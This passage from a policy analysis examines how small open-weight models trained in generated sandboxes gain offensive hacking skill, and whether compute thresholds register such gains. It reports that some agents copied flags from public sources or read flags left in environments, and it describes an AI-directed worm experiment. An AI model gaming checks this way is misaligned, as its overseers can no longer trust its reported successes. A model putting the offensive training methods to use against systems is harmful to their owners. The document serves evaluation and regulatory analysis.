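| Bug archive (MiMo-V2.6) | Tens of thousands of confirmed bugs | For the 9-billion-parameter model, data from the larger MiMo models | Whether the crash matches the bug report |

Limits on access to the best closed models did little to stop this work. Zhuo and colleagues avoided models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because of restrictions on using them to train other models, and used open-weight models as teachers instead. The write-ups, the challenge archive and the bug reports are also public, and they exist because students and defenders need them. Withdrawing them would hurt security education and software repair, and copies would remain.

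The teacher's ability is the more serious constraint. CTF-Dojo's teachers left 384 of the 658 challenges unsolved, and those added nothing to the training set. Someone who relies on open-weight teachers therefore has to wait for a better one or use reinforcement learning to go beyond what the teacher can solve. The wait may be short, since each stronger open-weight model can also serve as a teacher.

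### Where the 2025 scores stand now

The 2025 results were good for open-weight models at the time, but they are now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. On Cybench, the best CTF-Dojo model solved 17.5 per cent of the challenges. *Section 3* of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports that the model solved all 35 of the challenges the company could run. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about the strongest models. For the same reason, *CT0* (2026) used the benchmark's subtask mode, which divides its 40 challenges into 171 smaller tasks. A specialised model with 4 billion parameters solved 21.1 per cent of these, compared with 7.6 per cent for the model it was built from.

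Models also do well on the easier challenges. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites a February evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the best models solved nearly all of the medium-to-hard challenges. The evaluation drew on public challenges for school and university students.

Scores on NYU CTF Bench have risen more slowly, at least for open models. The best CTF-Dojo model solved 10.4 per cent of the challenges, and the best Cyber-Zero model solved 13.5 per cent. In May 2026, *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that Kimi-K2.5, a much larger open model, solved 30.4 per cent in a single try. It solved 54.7 per cent with up to 16 attempts per challenge and a harness that could rewrite its own instructions and tools after failed attempts.

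Scores on old public challenges probably overstate every model's skill, because the solutions are all over the internet. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested the same older models on NYU CTF Bench and in five live competitions with new challenges. The success rate was 14.4 per cent on the benchmark and 6.3 per cent in the live competitions. The competitions may also have been harder, so memorised answers may not explain the whole difference.

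The before-and-after comparisons in the 2025 work are more reliable than the scores, because each comparison used the same starting model and the same tests, and the team removed training material that overlapped with the tests. The comparisons are decent evidence that the method adds skill, but a poor guide to how much skill a small model can have today.

### Why hacking is easy to mark

This kind of training may need tens of thousands of scores for each update to the model, which is too many for people to assign. Fan and colleagues point out that a computer can judge success in a security task with one check, such as whether a flag matches. They contrast this with ordinary programming, where thorough tests take a lot of work to write and can still miss mistakes. A sandboxed computer is also easy to copy and reset, so thousands of attempts can run at once and a failed attack wastes almost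 no resources.

The check covers only the outcome, not how the model reached it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined 1,056 captured flags and found that genuine solves looked very different from shortcuts, some of which involved reading a flag left in the environment. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search, its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from about 13 to 24 per cent. The logs contained 63 cases in which it had copied a flag from a public source. If a trainer kept such attempts as successes, the model would learn to look up answers.

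Trainers can reduce this problem with some effort. Before training, Xiaomi had a separate AI agent look for shortcuts in its environments, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until the agent found no more. Detected cheating then stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout the final run. A small team may be less thorough, and its model might score well in training while learning little about breaking into systems.

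Some parts of a real attack are also hard to check automatically. A program can detect that a model has taken control of a test machine, but it can't easily determine whether a real employee would have believed an email or a real security team would have noticed the intrusion.

### Biology and persuasion

The lack of a verifier is a much bigger obstacle in biology. Software can score some narrow steps, such as a prediction of a protein's shape when the true shape is known. But testing whether an organism or a substance behaves as intended requires a laboratory experiment, which may take weeks and be expensive. Nobody can run tens of thousands of these experiments between training updates. A simulation could replace them only to the extent that it is accurate, and a model trained on a poor simulation would learn to exploit its errors.

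Persuasion poses a different difficulty because testing it involves people. A language model can judge whether a message sounds convincing, but training against such a judge teaches a model to convince the judge. An operator with a large online audience could measure how real people respond, which might be enough for some narrow aims, such as getting clicks. This would be slower than using a sandbox and would happen in public. Permanent changes in people's beliefs are even harder to measure.

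Xiaomi names scientific research as a field where reliable verification is hard to build, and relies on demonstrations and distillation there. But it also used reinforcement learning on office work and website design, with language models doing some of the marking, and the 9-billion-parameter model improved by about 8 points on the internal tests for each. Those tests probably reward much the same things as the training did, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a human customer would notice. For security tasks, Xiaomi rejected a language model as judge because it gave different verdicts on the same answer.

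If judges improve, more dangerous skills may become trainable this way. For now, evidence that a small model can learn to hack from generated tasks is only weak evidence that one could learn to make a biological weapon. Supervised fine-tuning needs no verifier, so a small model could still learn biology from textbooks or a stronger model, but it would have no automatic way to find out which of its own ideas work.

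## What small models trained this way can and cannot do

Normann and colleagues at TU Wien trained PrivEsc-LLM, a model with 4 billion parameters, in generated environments. It came close to one of the best closed models at a single step of a computer intrusion, but did badly on the one kind of task that they had kept out of training. Tests of other small models mostly fit the same pattern, although several measure something easier than readers might assume from the headline figures.

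### The PrivEsc-LLM experiment

The task is Linux privilege escalation, in which someone with access to an ordinary user account tries to gain root access, which gives full control of the machine. This is a middle step of an intrusion. The model does not have to choose a target, break in from outside, avoid detection or use the control it gains.

The team wrote ten generators, each of which plants one family of weakness in a fresh sandbox, such as a password left in a file. Names, passwords and file locations change from task to task. The flag is a random secret in a file that only root can read. An open-weight teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, attempted these tasks. The team fine-tuned a general-purpose model, Qwen3 4B, on 2,000 of the teacher's successful trajectories, then trained it with reinforcement learning on generated tasks.

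In the final test, each model attempted 12 fixed scenarios from an earlier benchmark 10 times each, for 120 attempts in all. The scenarios cover techniques that standard security courses teach, and two professional penetration testers (people companies hire to break into their systems) judged the selection representative. The main measure is the share of attempts that reached root within 20 rounds, where a round is one reply from the model and the commands it triggers.

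To avoid training the model on the test, the team removed the passwords, file paths and program names in the 12 scenarios from the generators, then searched every trajectory for them and rejected any match. A later audit found none left. The team used a separate set of generated tasks to make all its decisions about training, and kept the 12 scenarios for the end. The details of these separate tasks did not overlap with those of the training tasks either. The published benchmark may have been in Qwen3 4B's pre-training data, but that would have helped the untrained version too, so it can't easily explain the improvement.

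These precautions made the details of the test new to the model, but ten of the 12 scenarios belong to families that the generators cover. An eleventh has no direct counterpart in training, but the untrained model could already solve it. The team deliberately left the twelfth scenario's family out of training to see whether the skill would transfer.

| Model | Fits a 32-gigabyte gaming card | Success within 20 rounds |
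|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 30.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, before training | Yes | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, after fine-tuning | Yes | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 80.8% |
| PrivEsc-LLM (after reinforcement learning) | Yes | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | No | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | No | 100% |

Fine-tuning contributed most of the gain, as it did for Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model. After training that cost an estimated $121, the finished model also beat Gemma 4 31B, which is nearly eight times larger, so size was again a poor guide to skill.

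With a limit of five rounds, PrivEsc-LLM outscored Claude Opus 4.7 as well, by 78.3 to 66.7 per cent. The lead mainly reflects speed, because training had pushed PrivEsc-LLM to finish this kind of task quickly, while Opus 4.7, a general model, took longer. A round can also contain many commands, and in one published run PrivEsc-LLM issued nine in the first round. Speed is useful to an attacker, but the five-round score doesn't show that the small model is better at hacking overall.

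Two things suggest the real gap to the strongest models is wider than 6.7 points. Opus 4.7 solved every task in the benchmark in the spring of 2026, so the benchmark can't measure how much more a stronger model could do. PrivEsc-LLM's score of 93.3 per cent is also probably slightly high, since the model scored 90.0 per cent when Normann and colleagues repeated the test with 240 new attempts and the same instructions.

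In the repeat, the improvement also held across three sets of instructions. With the barest set, the untrained model's score fell from 42.1 to 21.7 per cent, while PrivEsc-LLM scored between 88.3 and 91.7 per cent on all three. In earlier work, a human penetration tester with seven years of experience had solved about 75 per cent of the scenarios, at roughly five minutes each. The tester had internet access and could use any tools, so the human and model scores aren't strictly comparable.

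### The family left out of training

In the withheld family, the user has access to software that runs containers, which are walled-off environments inside a machine, and can misuse it to control the machine itself. PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and the eight failures were its only ones in the main test. Allowing 60 rounds instead of 20 added one success. The model found the opening in every failed attempt and usually got partway through exploiting it, but then it repeated steps that had already failed.

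Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, solved this scenario in all ten attempts without any special training. Normann and colleagues think the 4-billion-parameter model probably learned too little about containers in pre-training, and that reinforcement learning tends to strengthen behaviour that is already there. If they are right, this training makes a small model reliable at tasks it can already partly do, but is much less effective at teaching it knowledge it lacks.

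That counts in favour of compute thresholds, because broad knowledge comes from pre-training, which uses most of the compute. But Gemma weakens the argument, because ordinary training rarely takes a model of its size past 10^25 FLOP. The model with the broader knowledge is therefore probably below the European threshold too.

One withheld family is weak evidence about transfer. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 6 to 51 per cent, and another family might have been much easier or harder. The unix-ctf project is better designed to test transfer because it withholds 15 families of techniques. Someone who wanted to teach the missing skill could also write an eleventh generator, which is probably not difficult, since the weakness is as well documented as the others. The failure is therefore reassuring about skills a model might pick up without anyone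 intending it, but much less so about skills someone sets out to teach.

Longer training on the same ten generators didn't help. Normann and colleagues tried four versions of the reward and measured success on held-out generated tasks every 100 steps. With each version, success on the held-out tasks peaked at 87 to 90 per cent and then declined, ending at 75 to 87 per cent, while success on the training tasks stayed high. They interpret this as overfitting, meaning the model was learning the particular training tasks at the expense of the general skill.

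Some of this decline may be chance. Each measurement comes from only 100 attempts, and the highest of ten noisy measurements is usually a little too high. The largest fall, from 90 to 75 per cent, is hard to explain by chance. It happened when the reward included a bonus for using few rounds, and the model often tried familiar attacks before it had evidence that they would work. More varied tasks might prevent this, but the experiment doesn't test that.

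Every machine in the benchmark also had a path to root. The model never had to conclude that no such path existed, so its behaviour on a properly secured machine is unknown.

### Two other specialists

Antares is a family of three models, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, that Cisco trained to find flaws in source code. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two stages of training. The model receives a general category of weakness and read-only access to a software project, and has at most 15 commands to find the files that contain the flaw. It doesn't attack anything, and defenders need this skill at least as much as attackers do.

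The test has 500 tasks from 290 real projects. Its score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of submitted files that were correct with the share of flawed files the model found. Antares-3B scored 0.223. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.221 at its normal setting and 0.229 at its highest, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, scored 0.186. The models Cisco started from scored close to zero.

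So a 3-billion-parameter model can match GPT-5.5 here, but both mostly fail at the task. The comparison may also favour Antares, because Cisco built both the benchmark and the models, and Antares had practised in exactly this set-up. GPT-5 scored 0.048, about half the score of the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which suggests that the test doesn't measure only skill at finding flaws.

Scores by project size are more informative than the average. In the 20 tasks with less than 100 kilobytes of code, Antares-3B scored 0.828 and Antares-1B 0.843, better than any other model. In the 223 tasks with more than 10 megabytes, GPT-5.5 did better. In the most complex quarter of tasks, Antares-3B scored below 0.04, and every model did very badly when a flaw was spread over five or more files. The small models search well when a few commands can cover most of the code, but are much worse at working out how the parts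 of a large system fit together, which even GPT-5.5 does poorly.

Antares provides some evidence of transfer. Vijay and colleagues also tested it on ordinary bug reports, where it had to find the code responsible, and Antares-3B performed nearly as well as a 4-billion-parameter model trained for that task. The new task requires much the same searching, reading and narrowing down as the old one, whereas the withheld family in the Vienna experiment required knowledge about a particular technology. Perhaps habits transfer more easily than facts, but two cases are too few to establish this.

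Cisco kept the 3-billion-parameter model for internal use. It released the two smaller ones but banned their offensive use because of the risk of misuse. Holding back the largest model probably does little to prevent misuse, because anyone can download the 1-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.209.

Hackphyr, an older specialist model, looks much broader at first. In *Hackphyr*, Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to plan an entire network attack, from the first scan to the theft of data. *AI Attackers in Your Pocket*, a summary by their own research group, Stratosphere IPS, reports a 94 per cent success rate in simpler scenarios with no defender, compared with 100 per cent for GPT-4. Hackphyr also did well on a network layout it had not seen before.

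The network is a simulation, however, in which the model chooses among five types of action, such as scanning a network or exploiting a service. In the scenarios that Rigaki and colleagues used, a valid action always works, so when the model chooses to exploit a service, the simulator grants it control. The test therefore measures planning, not the ability to carry out the plan. Even so, the model sometimes got stuck looking for services over and over. The simulation has an optional defender that can end the game when an attacker repeats itself, so even a simple defender could stop a model caught in such a loop.

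### Where untrained models fail

Small models often fail at execution when they work on real software. The clearest demonstration is a November 2026 study of models without special training. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of Qwen models (4 to 35 billion parameters) on ten tasks from CyberGym, one of the benchmarks Xiaomi used. In each task, the model gets a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce a file that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one.

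The models, which run on one graphics card, succeeded in 211 of 360 attempts, but two of the ten tasks accept almost any file as a solution. On the four hardest tasks, the models succeeded in 27 of 144 attempts. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters each failed all 12 of their attempts at these four tasks, while the best configuration, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 8 of 12.

García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that size acts as a threshold on the hard tasks, because no model below 27 billion parameters solved any of them. This supports a compute threshold less than it seems to, because the 35-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, and it solved as many hard attempts as the 27-billion-parameter model of the same generation. Trained on the same amount of text, it would use about a ninth of that model's training compute.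 Generation mattered too, since the oldest 27-billion-parameter model solved only 1 of 12. With 12 attempts per configuration, differences of one or two are not meaningful, but the difference between 1 and 8 probably is.

In nearly all the attempts the team examined, including the failures, the models identified the right function and flaw within the first few messages. When they failed, it was at building a file that reached the flaw. In 13 of the 36 attempts on an image-processing program, they never produced a file with the correct opening bytes, so the program rejected every file before reaching the flaw. One model submitted 243 different files with the same wrong first byte. Another made that mistake 27 times, then inspected its file, corrected the byte and succeeded.

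Training may fix much of this. The 9-billion-parameter model that scored zero was a general-purpose model, and training made Xiaomi's model of the same size much better at reproducing known flaws. The November study used more powerful hardware than most people have at home. Its card had 96 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the Vienna team's. The parameters of the best configuration take up 27 gigabytes, so it would only just fit on the smaller card.

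Faulty code was also the main obstacle in a larger experiment. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and had an open-weight model direct it without further training. They ran the worm 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. The model ran on a single data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it may be too large to count as a small model here.

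The worm identified the right weakness in 82 per cent of its attempts and gained administrator control in 44 per cent. Malformed code or commands caused 66 per cent of the failures at the exploitation stage, after the model had chosen a suitable approach. The worm still took control of 23 of the 33 machines on average, because its copies could keep trying.

This is the best evidence that a model of roughly this size can sustain a long attack, but the conditions favored the attacker. Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness in every machine and installed no antivirus software, active firewalls or monitoring. The model could therefore make repeated clumsy attempts without consequence, though such attempts would be among the easiest things to notice on a monitored network.

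One of their findings shows that reference material can make up for some of what a small model did not learn in pre-training. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. When the harness supplied public information about these flaws, the model succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Reference material might also have raised PrivEsc-LLM's score on the withheld family, but Normann and colleagues did not test this.

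*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker result. The researchers connected an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to real security tools and had it attack a practice machine full of known weaknesses. The model completed 10.9 per cent of a checklist. It invented commands, misread tool output and often failed to recover from mistakes, even though the harness ranked the possible targets and blocked some common errors. The scoring was strict, because it counted only verified control of the machine and gave no credit for useful partial progress.

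The paper emphasises that the model could observe, decide and act through a whole cycle with no human help, and treats reliability as something that better models will provide. They may well provide it, but the current result of 10.9 per cent on a machine designed for people to break into is poor. Hackphyr scored 94 per cent, but the difference can't simply be credited to training, because Hackphyr also worked in a simulation where every valid action succeeds.

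### How far to trust the successes

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) calls it a "consistent finding" that small specialist models match or beat much larger general ones. In one of its examples, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on tool manuals and more than 300 write-ups outperformed Llama-3-70B on a test of reasoning about penetration testing. In another, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 walkthroughs more than doubled its completion rate on a benchmark, to 72.72 per cent.

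The larger model in such comparisons is sometimes weak. Llama-3.3-70B, a later version of the model in the first example, scored 0.012 in Cisco's test, lower than a general model with 2 billion parameters. Beating a model of that family is not evidence that a small model is near the frontier. The Vienna experiment's comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 is a much harder test.

Researchers also have little reason to publish a training run that fails, so the literature may be consistent partly because failures go unreported. Most of the training failures that do appear are in papers reporting overall success, such as the declining held-out scores in Vienna or the cryptography model that learned to collect partial credit on hard tasks. You and colleagues report something close to a failure, but they did no training. It is therefore hard to say how often a less expert team using the same approach would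 produce a useful model.

Trained models may also be fragile in ways their own tests don't reveal. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) cites research across 16 environments in which agents fine-tuned on trajectories did much worse after slight changes to the interface. Normann and colleagues varied the instructions but kept the same tools and command format, so their model could still have this weakness.

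Reported failures also warrant some caution, because they go out of date quickly. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe an early test in which GPT-4 exploited most of a set of recently disclosed flaws, while all eight open models exploited none. In 2026 the worm's model, which runs on a single graphics card, exploited new flaws in most of its attempts.

### One skill or several

Privilege escalation is only one of several steps in an intrusion. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with an independent 93 per cent chance of success. The attack succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. If one of the steps is unfamiliar and has only a 20 per cent chance, the figure drops to 15 per cent. A model with one gap in its training may therefore be far less dangerous than its average score suggests. Its chance of success rises if it can retry without penalty. At 44 per cent per attempt, five independent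 attempts give about a 94 per cent chance of at least one success.

An obvious way to fill the gaps is to train several specialists. The Vienna method leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, an adapter. Normann and colleagues point out that each task could have its own adapter and that training a new one would not damage the others. They add that one copy of the underlying model could be used with all of them, with little extra memory. A home computer that can run one specialist could therefore probably run ten.

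They did not build such a set, which would also need something to choose the specialist for each step, pass on what earlier steps discovered, and notice when a plan has failed. Small models are especially weak at noticing failure, as the loops in the Vienna, Alicante and Prague experiments show. Hackphyr suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to choose sensible steps, at least when every step works. A larger open-weight model could also plan and leave the individual steps to specialists, but its user would then need more than a gaming graphics card.

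None of these experiments combined a planner with several trained specialists on real systems. The worm experiment came closest, but it used a model with no specialist training, had a good deal of help from its harness, and ran on a network that nobody was monitoring.

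## How much training compute a specialised skill adds

A compute threshold can reflect a new skill only if teaching that skill adds noticeably to a model's total training compute. Teaching privilege escalation to PrivEsc-LLM, a 4-billion-parameter model, added very little. The increase was probably far larger for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters that became much better at hacking through post-training alone. Better harnesses and longer attempts also raise a model's success rate without adding any training compute. The FLOP totals for both models are estimates from chip hours and token counts.

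### The sums for PrivEsc-LLM

Normann and colleagues trained the model on four H100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced after the A100. Fine-tuning took 6,007 seconds, and reinforcement learning took 41,579 seconds to reach the version they kept:

4 × (6,007 + 41,579) ≈ 190,000 chip-seconds ≈ 53 chip-hours

At the rental price they assume, $2.29 an hour, this gives the reported $121. An H100 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the number format that most training uses, so the two stages together can't have exceeded:

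190,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 53,000 times less than the European threshold of 10^25, and 530,000 times less than the 10^26 of the American states.

The real figure is lower, because chips are idle much of the time. The fine-tuning stage processed about 175 million tokens, counting repeats, so the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 6 × (4 × 10^9) × (1.75 × 10^8) ≈ 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. That is about 18 per cent of what the chips could have done in that time.

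Fine-tuning cost about $15 of the $121 total and produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement, while reinforcement learning cost the other $106. The last points are usually the hardest to gain, so reinforcement learning may still have been worthwhile, but even within one project the amount of compute used was a poor guide to the skill gained.

### What the $121 leaves out

The figure covers only the runs that led to the finished model. Normann and colleagues exclude the teacher's attempts, comparisons between training methods, tuning and testing.

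Their paper has enough detail for a rough estimate of most of the missing training. They tried four versions of the reward, each in a run more than three times as long as the finished model needed, and made five shorter trial runs. If all these runs went at the same speed, the total was about 770 chip-hours. Up to 17 fine-tuning runs would add another 110. The whole project comes to roughly 900 chip-hours, which is about $2,000 and at most 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP. This is still 3,000 times below the European threshold, so unreported failures are very unlikely to bring the total up to it.

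On this estimate, the finished model accounts for only 6 per cent of the training compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports a milder version of the same pattern at several large developers, including Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. A rule that counts only the final run therefore misses most of the compute used to develop a model.

The cost of the teacher's work is harder to estimate. The successful trajectories that the team kept total about 19 million tokens, or about $5 at the teacher's price for output. The actual cost was higher, because some of the teacher's attempts failed and it reprocessed its earlier steps in every round. A rule could also add the teacher's own training compute to the student's total. That would make the total much larger, but it would do the same for every harmless model trained on another model's outputs.

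The team published its code, training data and finished model, so repeating the work costs about $121 and getting the model is free.

### The share of the base model's compute

Under the EU's one-third rule, the original model is Qwen3 4B. Its training took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP if it used 3.3 trillion tokens, as in the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example, or about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP if it used 36 trillion, the largest training set in the Commission's examples.

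PrivEsc-LLM's training added at most 0.24 per cent more compute in the first case and 0.02 per cent in the second. It would have needed at least 140 times as much compute to add one-third. Training ten such specialists, one for each of ten steps in an intrusion, would add less than 3 per cent.

Heim and Koessler's estimate that fine-tuning adds about 1 per cent to training compute is therefore too high in this case. They also assumed that such a small addition would make little difference, which is wrong at least for this one skill.

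### GLM-5.3 as a natural experiment

GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says the new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The two models therefore form a natural experiment in which pre-training stays fixed and post-training increases.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% |
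| ExploitBench: progress towards an exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym: working exploits in 2 hours | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitGym: working exploits in 6 hours | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| DeepSWE: software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools: expert questions | 54.7% | 62.5% |

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest of the three security tests. It counts a success only if the model runs unauthorised code and a second AI agent confirms that the model used the intended flaw. ExploitBench gives partial credit and pools three runs, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 per cent does not mean that it can fully exploit half of the targets. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, scored 32.2 per cent in Z.ai's tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when American and British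 government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not achieve the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 tasks.

The two-hour ExploitGym figures also depend on speed, because Z.ai adjusted the time limits for how many tokens each model produces per second. But speed can't explain much of the gain, because GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours, while GLM-5.2 solved 39 in six hours. Z.ai ran these tests itself, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model on its index of hacking skill.

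According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai specifically had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding flaws. The hacking skill therefore did not appear on its own, though Z.ai calls the new skill "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than the company expected. DeepLearning.AI's article adds that the model became better at exploiting flaws than the company had intended.

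The scores only partly support that distinction. ExploitBench more than doubled while CyberGym rose by 7 points, but CyberGym had far less room to rise. As a share of what GLM-5.2 got wrong, the improvement was 32 per cent on CyberGym and 40 per cent on ExploitBench, which is not a big difference. Software engineering also improved a lot. The experiment shows that post-training can raise hacking skill on a fixed base, but it can't separate the effect of the security tasks from that of general practice at long programming jobs.

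Generated environments played a large part in this. Z.ai needed more environments than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build them, along with the reward signals for some tasks. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable. Its verdicts counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected unfinished work.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes copying the outputs of American models as a minor factor in the gain, although some people suspect that Chinese laboratories mostly rely on it. The article cites Z.ai's own account of using more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. If the article is right, cutting off access to American models would not have prevented most of the gain.

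### Whether GLM-5.3 crossed 10^25

The base model descends from GLM-5. In the technical report *GLM-5* (2026), the company, also known as Zhipu AI, and Tsinghua University give the two numbers that the formula needs. The model uses 40 billion parameters per token and read 28.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about two-thirds of the European threshold. Adding 30 per cent, the Commission's margin of error, would raise the total to 8.9 × 10^24, still below the threshold. The 28.5 trillion tokens already include the "mid-training" stages, in which GLM-5 learned to handle long documents and agent tasks.

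Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, reports that Z.ai then changed part of GLM-5.2's attention mechanism during additional mid-training. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, also from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed, so it is unclear how much text this took. But GLM-5's own mid-training used 1.55 trillion tokens, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and repeating all of it would bring the total only to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

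So only post-training could plausibly take the model past the threshold. The original 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP falls short by about 3.2 × 10^24, so post-training would have to add almost half as much compute again. If a regulator counts the operations for generating each token (2 per active parameter) as well as those for learning from it (6), Z.ai would have had to train on about 10 trillion tokens of attempts to reach the threshold. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, that is 100 million attempts.

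3.2 × 10^24 FLOP is a huge amount of compute, but a large company could manage it. It would occupy about 3,000 H100s for a month at 40 per cent of peak speed, or about 7,000 at the 18 per cent that the Vienna fine-tuning seems to have reached. A month is roughly right for the last step, because GMI Cloud, which rents out AI chips, relays Z.ai's statement that it scaled up post-training over the previous month. The total also includes the post-training of GLM-5 and GLM-5.2.

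GLM-5.3's training compute is therefore probably below 10^25 FLOP, but not by a safe margin, and only Z.ai can say for certain. It is almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP, because reaching that would take more than 14 times the base model's compute.

Crossing the compute threshold would in any case be a poor measure of what changed between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.2 was already over the threshold, GLM-5.3 crossed no new one, even though it produced more than three times as many working exploits. Its developer would, however, already have had a duty to assess such risks. If both models are under the threshold, the compute presumption applies to neither. Epoch AI puts GLM-4-Plus, an older model from the same company, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate it labels low-precision. If that figure is roughly right, a regulator who ranked the company's models by compute would have worried most about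 GLM-4-Plus instead of GLM-5.3.

### Gains from a better harness

A harness can raise a model's success rate without changing its parameters. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for open-weight models that divides an attack into stages. A planning agent proposes several approaches, other agents try them in parallel, and a controller accepts progress only when there is evidence for it. The agents share a record of what has worked and failed, and receive notes written for their stage and role, so some of the skill comes from human experts.

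The team compared three harnesses using the same GLM-5.2 weights and an eight-hour limit per task. On Cybench's 40 competition challenges, a basic harness solved 33, a general coding harness called OpenCode solved 35, and DoGNAVY-Exploit solved 39. CVE-Bench uses 40 serious flaws in real web applications. The difference there was much larger when the model had to find the flaw itself, with the basic harness succeeding on 20, OpenCode on 26 and DoGNAVY-Exploit on 39. When the model received a description of the flaw, the scores were 34, 35 and 40. Much of the better harness's advantage therefore came from helping the model decide where to look.

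The comparison on ExploitGym is looser. Testing all 869 tasks would have cost too much, so the team's security experts chose 225 for GLM-5.2 and 485 for GLM-5.3. With the DoGNAVY-Exploit harness, GLM-5.2 solved 79 of its tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 157. With the coding harness Claude Code, they had solved 39 and 130 of the full set. The success rates aren't comparable, because the experts may have chosen tasks that suited their system. The counts are more useful, since leaving tasks out can only lower them. By count, DoGNAVY-Exploit at least doubled GLM-5.2's total, though it had eight hours per task instead of six.

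These counts exclude the 31 times GLM-5.2 and the 40 times GLM-5.3 got in through a flaw other than the intended one. The exclusion makes sense in a benchmark, but an attacker could use either kind of flaw.

Running several agents at once used more computation, which explains some of the gain but not all of it. In a separate test on 40 tasks with GLM-5.3, the full system solved 30. It solved 18 without parallel agents and 24 without the expert notes, and both of these versions used over 70 per cent more tokens than the full system.

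### Gains from longer attempts

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to give it more time. In Z.ai's tests, extending the limit from two hours to six raised the ExploitGym count from 105 to 130 for GLM-5.3, from 36 to 70 for Kimi K3 and from 216 to 293 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Short limits therefore understate what a model can do. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues tested the earlier GLM-5.1 with a two-hour limit, it used 118 of the 120 minutes on average and solved four tasks.

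Tripling GLM-5.2's time added at most ten solved tasks, while the extra post-training behind GLM-5.3 added 91 at the same six-hour limit. When a model lacks the skill, more time seems to help much less than more training.

The Vienna experiment suggests the same for small models. DeepSeek V3.2, a large open-weight model without special training, gained root in 52.5 per cent of attempts within 20 rounds and 92.5 per cent within 60. PrivEsc-LLM achieved almost exactly the latter rate within 20 rounds. Untrained Qwen3 4B rose only from 42.1 to 47.5 per cent with the extra rounds in the repeat test. Extra rounds can make up for a strong model's slowness but do little for a weak model, which is one reason why someone with a home computer would train a model.

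Normann and colleagues estimate that each successful escalation cost $0.002 with PrivEsc-LLM and $0.18 with Claude Opus 4.7, so the savings cover PrivEsc-LLM's $121 training cost after about 700 successes. On the much harder tasks of ExploitGym, running DoGNAVY-Exploit with GLM-5.3 cost about $21 per task, so six tasks cost about as much as training PrivEsc-LLM.

### Which counts register which gain

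| Source of the gain | Pre-training compute only | All training compute | EU one-third rule | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivEsc-LLM's training | No | No: it adds at most 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP | No | Yes, if someone tests the trained model |
| GLM-5.3's post-training | No | At 10^25, only if it took the total over the line; at 10^26, almost certainly not | For an outsider who did the same, only above about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |
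| A better harness | No | No | No | Only if testers use an equally good one |
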